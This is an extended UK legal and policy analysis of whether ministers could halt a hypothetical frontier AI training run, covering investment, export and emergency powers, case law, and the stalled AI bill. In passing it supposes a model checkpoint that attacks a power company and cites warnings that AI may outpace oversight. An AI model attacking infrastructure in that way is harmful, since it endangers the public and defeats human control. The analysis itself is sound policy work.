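LetterOne accepted that some order was justified but argued for a milder one. The High Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024) describes the alternative package that ministers had considered and rejected, which included outside audits, limits on what the owners could learn about the network, and government approval of board appointments. Mrs Justice Farbey gave weight to the minister's judgment and concluded that only a sale would protect national security.

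FTDI's owner lost its challenge in the High Court in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The judges made their own assessment of whether the order was proportionate, as human rights law requires, but gave the minister's view great respect. They adopted Farbey's remark that the difference between this assessment and a check for irrationality is "conceptually sound but in practice small". They found that the order failed to state proper reasons, which the Act requires, but upheld it because the minister had reasons and had merely left them out.

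These rulings weaken one of the developer's better arguments against a training ban, that an on-site inspector or a locked-down building would be enough. The court in FTDI asked whether a milder measure would work *equally well*. Safeguards at a data centre would reduce the danger, but a minister can nearly always say that stopping the run would reduce it more.

### Judges decide what the words mean

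Neither case tested the questions that make a stop order doubtful. LetterOne did not dispute that a trigger event had taken place and created a risk, and FTDI's owner had clearly bought more than 75% of a company. A court would have to interpret the Act to decide whether renting chips counts as gaining control of an asset, and judges do not defer to ministers on what an Act means, even when national security is at stake.

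The minister has six months to call in a deal after becoming "aware" of it. In FTDI, the government argued that only the minister's personal knowledge counted. The judges held that the knowledge of officials in the Investment Security Unit counts too, but that the six months start only when those officials realise that the deal may need investigating. What other departments know does not count unless they tell the unit.

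This makes the Act more useful in case 1, where a British company trains on its own cluster. A minister from another department could have formally opened the data centre in 2025 without starting the shorter time limit for a call-in. If nobody in the unit had considered the chip purchase a possible security problem, the government could still call it in two years later, within the five-year limit. It would then have to show that the danger came from the purchase.

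Judges have recently given ministers more latitude in assessing risk. In July 2025 the Home Secretary banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. The Divisional Court ruled against her in February 2026 in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), partly because it thought the group's activities had not yet become serious enough. The Court of Appeal restored the ban in June in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). It held that the lower court had allowed the minister too little latitude and given too little weight to where the group's conduct was heading.

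A government lawyer defending a stop order would cite that passage early, since the case against a training run is usually about future harm. But the Court of Appeal counted three past terrorist attacks on property, and a developer whose model has only done badly in tests has no such record. Judicial deference would also do little to help the government defend a direction under the cyber security bill if the dispute is about *whose* computer system must be under threat.

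### An export order with another aim

In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they received under a national milk scheme. The minister had the power to refer such complaints to a committee but refused, partly because he would be expected to act if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords held that a minister must use a statutory power to promote the policy and objects of the Act, which judges work out by reading the Act as a whole.

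This argument applies most obviously to an export control order whose real aim is to stop domestic computation. One example is the 12-month order against the foreign developer in case 3, which bans error reports and logs from leaving Britain so that engineers abroad cannot keep the run going. The developer would say that the Export Control Act is about the movement of goods and technology, and that the minister is using it to switch off a computer. It would look for proof in his speeches and in the advice he received, because the government has a duty of candour in judicial review and must explain honestly how he reached the decision. If he had told the Commons that the order would "shut this thing down", the developer would have strong evidence that his aim was to stop the run.

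The government's best reply is that the Act exists to keep dangerous technology from spreading, and that people could learn how to train a frontier model from the logs of a run. If that was a real reason for the order, the disruption to the run is a side effect. The government could cite a 1905 case in which a railway company complained that Westminster's council had used its power to build public lavatories as a pretext for building a pedestrian subway, which the power did not cover. The House of Lords sided with the council because the council had genuinely wanted the lavatories and people needed a way to reach them.

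So a judge might ask whether the minister would have made the same order if the order could not slow the run. The answer is surely yes for the ban on exporting finished weights but doubtful for the ban on logs, particularly if the government had never before shown any interest in controlling logs. The court would most likely strike out the ban on logs and leave the ban on weights, and the run would continue.

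The government could also argue that a 12-month order does not need any of the reasons listed in the Act, so Parliament must have let the minister decide its purpose. *Padfield* counts against that argument, because the minister in that case also claimed unlimited discretion.

Winning in court may not change the outcome, though. After the ruling, the minister sent the farmers' complaint to the committee, which agreed with them, but he still declined to change the price. Similarly, a minister who lost a case over a poorly targeted export order could make a new order under a different Act the next day.

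### Picking on one company, without warning

In 2009 the Treasury directed British financial firms not to deal with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the direction in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). Judges now use the proportionality test from that case. They ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it, and whether the harm to those affected outweighs the benefit.

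The Treasury lost by five votes to four on the substance. The majority thought that the risk the Treasury described came with international banking in general, and that it had not justified singling out one Iranian bank. A stop order made by emergency regulations could face the same objection if it names a single developer. The order is easier to defend if that developer's own checkpoint has attacked a power company and nobody else's has. If the evidence is a letter from experts about frontier training in general, naming one developer repeats the Treasury's mistake. The government might be able to reply that no other run of that size was under way in Britain, which could well be true.

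The bank won by six to three on procedure, because the Treasury had given it no chance to respond before acting. A developer that first heard of a stop order when officials arrived to enforce it would make the same complaint. But a developer could send a checkpoint abroad with only a few hours' warning, so the minister would have a reason not to give notice that the Treasury lacked. The Court of Appeal also accepted in June 2026 that the Home Secretary had no duty to consult Palestine Action first, because the Terrorism Act impliedly ruled it out. Under the investment law, the minister's safest course would be to make an interim order without notice, then give the developer a proper chance to respond before any final order. Even a developer that proves unfairness may get no remedy, because judges must normally refuse one if a fair procedure would very probably have led to much the same result.

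### Who pays for idle chips

The European Convention on Human Rights gives companies as well as people a right to the "peaceful enjoyment" of their possessions. The courts distinguish between taking property, which normally calls for compensation, and controlling its use, which normally does not, even if the owner loses a great deal. A halt looks like control, because the developer still owns its chips and its checkpoint and may be able to use the chips for something else. If officials deleted the only checkpoint, that would look much more like a taking.

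LetterOne appealed for compensation. It had invested £143.7 million in Upp by the time it sold the company to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023, and it said that buyers had offered less because they knew it had to sell. The Court of Appeal (*L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025) was prepared to assume that the order had taken LetterOne's property, but still refused to order compensation. LetterOne had sold on the open market and kept the proceeds. Parliament could have included a compensation scheme in the investment law but had not, and the judges thought both Parliament and ministers deserved a wide margin of judgment on the point. They also noted that the law lets the government offer financial help.

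LetterOne has since argued in the Supreme Court that the government acted unlawfully by forcing the sale without adequate compensation, according to Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale*. If LetterOne wins, forced sales will become more expensive for the government, though a temporary halt without compensation would still be easier to defend than a forced sale without it.

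A developer's best precedent is probably *Mott v Environment Agency* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld compensation for a salmon fisherman after the agency cut his permitted catch so far that his fishery became almost worthless. The limit was formally only a control on his fishing, but he had borne nearly all the cost of protecting the salmon. A start-up that had put everything into one training run could make a similar argument, but a company the size of Google could not.

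### How fast a run could move

Copying the files is the easy part of moving a training run abroad. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, including the extra numbers that training software keeps for each weight. An ordinary business-grade fibre link of 10 gigabits a second could send that in a little over three hours. Fifteen trillion words and word fragments of training text, about what Meta used for Llama 3, would take another 13 hours or so. Many developers will already have copies of both in another country, as a precaution against fire.

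The harder part is finding 20,000 suitable chips available in one place. A company like Google could move its less urgent work aside, perhaps within days. A start-up would have to rent chips, and could wait months when they are scarce. If the new machines use a different kind of chip, engineers also have to adapt the software and check that the model still learns properly, which could add weeks.

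Most of the computing capacity a developer could move a run to is in the United States. Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide dataset and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else, including Britain. These shares are rough because the dataset covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for a site in northern Norway with 100,000 Nvidia chips, several times what the hypothetical run needs.

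If officials halted the run on 1 March and the developer resumed abroad three weeks later on the same number of chips, it would finish on 1 June instead of 11 May. With half as many chips, it would finish on 12 August.

The developer would put these dates to the judge and argue that the order is disproportionate if it delays a dangerous model by three weeks but makes a British data centre lose its biggest customer. The developer could also quote the Cabinet Office's own objection to a kill switch, that people could carry on elsewhere. The government could reply that three weeks is long enough to test a checkpoint and warn the power companies.

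### Leaving can create the missing trigger

Export and investment laws give the government few ways to stop a British company that trains at home on its own chips, but more if the company tries to move the run abroad. Sending the checkpoint to Virginia is a transfer out of the United Kingdom, and renting a cluster there is arguably a trigger event if London staff supervise the run. If the company instead gives the project to an American parent, the parent may gain a new right to use the weights. The government can call in a planned deal, so it might stop the move before it happens.

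That depends on finding out in time, and nobody has to report any of these arrangements. A parent with a long-standing licence to use everything its subsidiary makes would gain nothing new. Once the run has restarted in America, the question is whom a British order still binds:

| | Export control order | Order under the investment law | Emergency regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British company, acting abroad | Its transfers of code and weights, and perhaps its hiring of computers | Yes | Disputed |
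| Its engineers in London | What they send abroad | Yes | Yes |
| A British engineer who moves to America | Transfers he or she makes | Yes | Disputed |
| A foreign parent | Only what it transfers out of Britain | Only if it carries on business in Britain | Only what it does in Britain |

The entries in the middle column apply where there is a trigger event and the order names or describes the person. A direction under the cyber security bill would be of little use after the move, because the British data centre would no longer be running the model.

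A parent company could deny that it carries on business in Britain. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) the Court of Appeal held that an English asbestos company was not present in the United States merely because it had a subsidiary there, and an American parent could argue that a British subsidiary does not make it present in Britain. That argument would be less convincing from a company that sells its own cloud services to British customers.

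Even where an order binds the parent, an American court would be very unlikely to enforce it, since courts generally do not enforce another country's penal laws. Extradition would also be difficult, because the UK-US treaty requires an offence punishable by a year or more in prison in both countries. Breaking emergency regulations carries at most three months, and training a model is not in itself a crime in America.

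Britain's remaining leverage is over whatever the group has in the country. The government could fine it under the investment law, and a court could seize its British assets if it defied an injunction. A company with thousands of staff and a large business here might stop the run to protect them, but one that had only rented a data centre in Slough could pay off the lease and leave. To switch off the machines in Virginia against their owner's will, British ministers would need the American government to act under its own law.

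## The delayed frontier AI bill, and how fast a new law could pass

Most doubts about the existing powers arise because Parliament wrote those powers for exports, takeovers, network security or disasters. An Act about training runs could settle these doubts. Labour promised legislation on frontier AI in 2024, but by early December 2026 the government had neither introduced a bill nor said when it would.

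### From a short bill to no bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls the later wording more tentative.

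Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, planned a short bill, and in November 2024 he said he would legislate within the next year. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed publishing the bill from before Christmas until at least the summer. They reportedly wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that covered copyright as well as safety.

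That delayed the safety rules while ministers tried to settle a much harder dispute over copyright. Musicians, authors and publishers wanted developers to pay for the works they trained on, while developers wanted to train without asking permission. Ministers could not settle it. By May 2026 the government had said it "no longer has a preferred option", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's monthly update, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

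The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of them an AI bill. The closest would let companies test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules. The government did not have to explain the omission. At the time, the copyright dispute was unresolved and the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, was struggling to keep his job. Rangarajan, of the think tank Policy Connect, wrote that nobody had expected an AI bill in the speech, though there were "murmurs" that one would arrive later in the year.

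Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was less encouraging at that autumn's Labour conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

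A more serious warning came on 30 November, when Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that he hopes for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit of large economies in November 2027. He accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner, and that the cyber security bill does not fully deal with AI.

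The Cabinet Office says the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider work on AI risks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Neither group had produced a timetable for a bill by early December. If the government waits for the summit, the hypothetical run that starts on 1 February 2027 will have finished six months before the summit begins.

### Could the short bill have stopped a run?

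Ministers never introduced Kyle's bill, so its contents are known mainly from what he told companies and from newspaper reports. It would have required companies to hand over their most powerful models for testing by the AI Security Institute. Kyle also planned to make the companies' voluntary agreements with the government legally binding, and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

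A duty to hand over models would have ended the institute's dependence on developers' goodwill, but it would not have stopped a training run. A developer could have given the institute its day 29 checkpoint, carried on training while the testers worked, and received alarming results on day 50 without any duty to act on them. If the duty applied only before release, the testers might not have seen the model until training was over. The results could still have given a minister evidence for a direction or emergency regulations.

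The plan to make voluntary agreements binding might have gone further. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. If the bill had turned this promise into law, a company that reached its own threshold during a training run would have had a legal duty to stop, which a court might have enforced.

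But each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. A minister who thought a run too dangerous would have had to show that the company had broken its own rules, which would have been hardest where those rules were vague. It is also unclear whether Kyle meant the Seoul promise or only the agreement that companies made at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to let governments test their models.

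### Lord Holmes's bill and other drafts

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, which is a bill from a parliamentarian who is not in the government. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell two weeks later when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025.

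His bill would create an AI Authority to find gaps in the law and coordinate the existing regulators. It would also require ministers to make regulations on training. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the authority a record of the third-party data they used and assure it that they had consent. Businesses that develop AI would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems. The regulations could create offences and fines.

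None of these provisions gives anyone the power to halt a training run. An auditor could find that a checkpoint was dangerous, but the bill does not set out what should happen next. A minister might use the consent rule to stop a run indirectly, by making it an offence to train on data without permission. That would cover a harmless model trained on pirated novels but not a dangerous one trained on licensed chemistry papers.

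Campaigners have published drafts too. The Trades Union Congress's draft, from April 2024, covers employers who use AI to make decisions about workers. That month the Center for AI Policy, an American campaign group, published a model bill that came much closer to a stop order. It would have required developers to get a permit before training the largest models and given officials emergency powers to halt work. The group wrote it for American agencies, but both ideas would work in a British Act.

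### What an Act would need

To reliably stop a domestic run, an Act would first have to define training and set a threshold. The hypothetical run uses about 70 trillion trillion operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion, which this run would pass on day 15. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 100 trillion trillion, and this run would never reach it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so ministers would need a power to change the threshold, preferably with a vote in Parliament. Models trained mainly on biological sequences can be dangerous without being large, and Biden's order set a much lower threshold for them.

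The developer would then have to report its plans. Biden's order covered planned training as well as training already under way. If a British Act required 30 days' notice, a developer starting a run on 1 February would have to tell the government by 2 January, and the government could ask for tests before training began.

The test for halting a run is the hardest part to write. If the minister had to prove that the model would cause serious harm, the run would usually finish first. If a general concern were enough, a minister could halt a company's run because the company was unpopular. One solution is to allow a halt of perhaps 14 days on reasonable suspicion, and to set a much higher standard for a longer one. The minister might need evidence that a checkpoint had a listed ability, such as designing a pathogen, and the developer might then have to show that it could contain the model. That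 burden is fair, since the developer has the model, the logs and the people who understand them. Renting the hypothetical run's chips while they sat idle for 14 days would cost about $13 million.

The Secretary of State is the obvious person to make the decision because the minister answers to Parliament. The Act could require the minister, except in an emergency, to obtain the AI Security Institute's written findings on the model before judging the risk to the country. It should also state whether it binds British companies that train models abroad.

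Data centre operators would need their own duties to know which customers were renting very large clusters, pause a job when ordered to, and keep its last checkpoint safe. They would also need protection if the customer sued for breach of contract. Penalties would have to deter a company spending millions of dollars a day, which probably means fines linked to worldwide turnover and personal liability for directors.

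A developer would also need a quick appeal. Judicial review is slow, and it mainly tests whether an order was lawful. A specialist tribunal could hear the developer within two weeks and decide whether the evidence justified the halt. Finally, the Act would need rules for resuming training. Without them, a minister could turn a temporary halt into a ban by doing nothing. The Act could list the tests a model must pass, give the testers a deadline, and let the order expire if they missed it.

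The existing laws have some of these parts, but not in a combination that suits training:

| | Export Control Act | National Security and Investment Act | Cyber security bill | Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training defined, with a threshold | No | No | No; its threshold measures a data centre's power | No, but regulations could do it |
| Duty to report runs | No; records linked to a control | No; some company deals | No; serious cyber incidents | No, but regulations could impose one |
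| Test for halting | None for training | Risk to national security from a deal | Compromise of a computer system, or the threat of one, that endangers national security | An emergency, with an urgent need for regulations |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister |
| Duties on data centres | Records and reports | Only in an order about a deal | Yes | Yes, for up to 30 days at a time |
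| Longest prison term | 10 years | 5 years | None | 3 months |
| Rules for resuming training | None | None | None | None, though regulations lapse after 30 days |

Under all four, the company would have to seek judicial review to overturn the order itself. The largest gap is in the reporting row, because a minister cannot use even a perfect stop power against a training run that nobody has reported.

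### Existing regulators and narrow changes

Ministers' argument for not writing this Act is that Britain relies on sector-by-sector oversight, as the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). A medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine, for example, and a financial regulator with AI in banking. The government had also stressed the role of specialist regulators on 20 November, in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee had called the law "patchy and confused" and complained that no single body coordinates it.

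Sector regulators know their fields, and most harm from AI happens when someone uses it. Parliament can also fill a particular gap quickly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of making or possessing a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke explains that this includes AI models optimised for the purpose. Because the offence covers making a model, British law can already forbid some training. The offence works because such a tool has an illegal purpose from the start, which a general-purpose model does not. A general-purpose model also has no sector while it is in training, so it is hard to see which specialist regulator would be responsible for it.

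Narayan has gone further and argued that no bill is needed because British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. He also said that the country lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that he thought the minister was overstating the copyright claim. Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence for it. A developer with neither will probably face a civil claim from the copyright owners rather than a prosecution.

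Copyright is therefore a poor substitute for a power to stop training runs. The owners of the works decide whether to sue, and they may settle for money even if the model is dangerous. They must also show that the copying happened in the UK. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK.

A better argument for patience comes from Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that new institutions with real expertise matter as much as new laws. He is right, and the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts, but it has no equivalent of the inspectors'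 statutory right to enter factories.

### A power to stop, and the price of having one

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes the opposite view from Reynolds. Its report has a section headed "Power to stop", but the gap it describes is in powers over deployment, not training. The committee thinks Britain may need five kinds of measure together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty might make a careful company stop on its own, because its directors would worry about liability, but it would do little to stop a company that sincerely believed its model was safe.

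Alex Sobel's kill switch clause was a more direct attempt, and some people inside the AI companies seem to want intervention too. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the Prime Minister as saying that he had gathered this from conversations with leading figures in the laboratories. The main reason to legislate early is that ministers can write a narrow power with proper safeguards before a crisis. Under pressure, they would probably ask for a broad one.

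Legislating early also has risks. Nobody yet knows which test results should justify a halt, and a badly chosen threshold could force university researchers to file reports while failing to cover a dangerous training run. A minister with a permanent power to stop computation might also use it for purposes Parliament never intended.

Reynolds doubts that a British law could do much to slow AI development, which is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter. His main worry is still access, including access to the technology Britain needs to defend itself. The day before he said this, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, much as aviation and drug companies submit to safety checks. She contrasted more than £2 trillion of annual spending on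 AI worldwide with £80 million for the AI Security Institute.

Reynolds's point is strong against compulsory tests on every model that a foreign company wants to sell in Britain, because the company could choose not to sell it here. It is much weaker against a power that covers only training in Britain, because an American company could train at home and sell its model to British hospitals without being subject to the power. The more relevant concern is investment, since a company choosing between Essex and northern Norway for a new cluster might prefer the country where no minister can switch it off. So little frontier training happens in Britain that the immediate loss and the immediate gain in safety would both be small.

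Some critics of regulation also dislike the present uncertainty. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one speaker complained that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules while the government left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 4 June, a speaker who wanted legislation told the Lords that "wait and see" had produced only partial, piecemeal and voluntary action (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The two would probably disagree about what the Act should say, but with a short Act that set clear limits, investors would at least know what ministers could and could not do.

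### From introduction to royal assent in six days

An ordinary bill would come too late for a run that had already started. The National Security and Investment Bill took 169 days to go from introduction on 11 November 2020 to royal assent on 29 April 2021. At that speed, a bill introduced on 1 February 2027 would become law on 20 July, ten weeks after the hypothetical run ends. The cyber security bill has already taken more than a year.

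Parliament can go much faster when the government and most MPs agree that it must. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on Thursday 19 March 2020. The Commons took all its remaining stages on Monday 23 March, the Lords dealt with it on the 24th and 25th, and it received royal assent on the 25th. If the Houses agree, they can take a bill's stages without leaving weeks between them.

Officials adapted the 2020 Coronavirus Bill, which was more than 300 pages long, from a draft pandemic influenza bill they had prepared after Exercise Cygnus, a government rehearsal for a flu pandemic in 2016. They therefore knew before the pandemic which rules on death registration, medical staff and court hearings they would want to change.

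The haste still caused problems. MPs were uneasy about passing such wide powers in a day, and ministers agreed to a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. Police and prosecutors misunderstood parts of the new law. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 prosecutions under the Act, it found that every one was wrong. Under a rushed AI law, an engineer could wrongly face prison for breaking a stop order if police confused training a model with running one.

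The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 is a closer model for a stop order. Ministers feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would let its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold. They recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April 2025, and the bill passed both Houses and received royal assent the same day. The Act lets a minister direct a steel company to keep equipment running, and lets officials enter the site, by force if necessary, to keep it running themselves. Disobeying a direction is punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament could create a similar power to switch off a computing cluster.

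A training bill would be harder to draft, because a training run is harder to define and observe than a blast furnace. It would also have to avoid singling out one company. A government bill that treats one private business differently from others of the same kind may be "hybrid", in which case those affected can normally petition against it before a committee. Parliament can set that procedure aside, but a bill that covers every training run above a threshold would avoid the issue.

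Suppose officials start drafting on 1 March 2027, day 29 of the run, and need six weeks. Ministers introduce the bill on 12 April, when Parliament returns from its Easter recess, and it takes four sitting days to pass, as the Coronavirus Bill did. It becomes law on 15 April, day 74, and can stop only the last 26 days of training. If the government already had a draft, it could introduce the bill on 1 March, and the bill could become law on 4 March, day 32.
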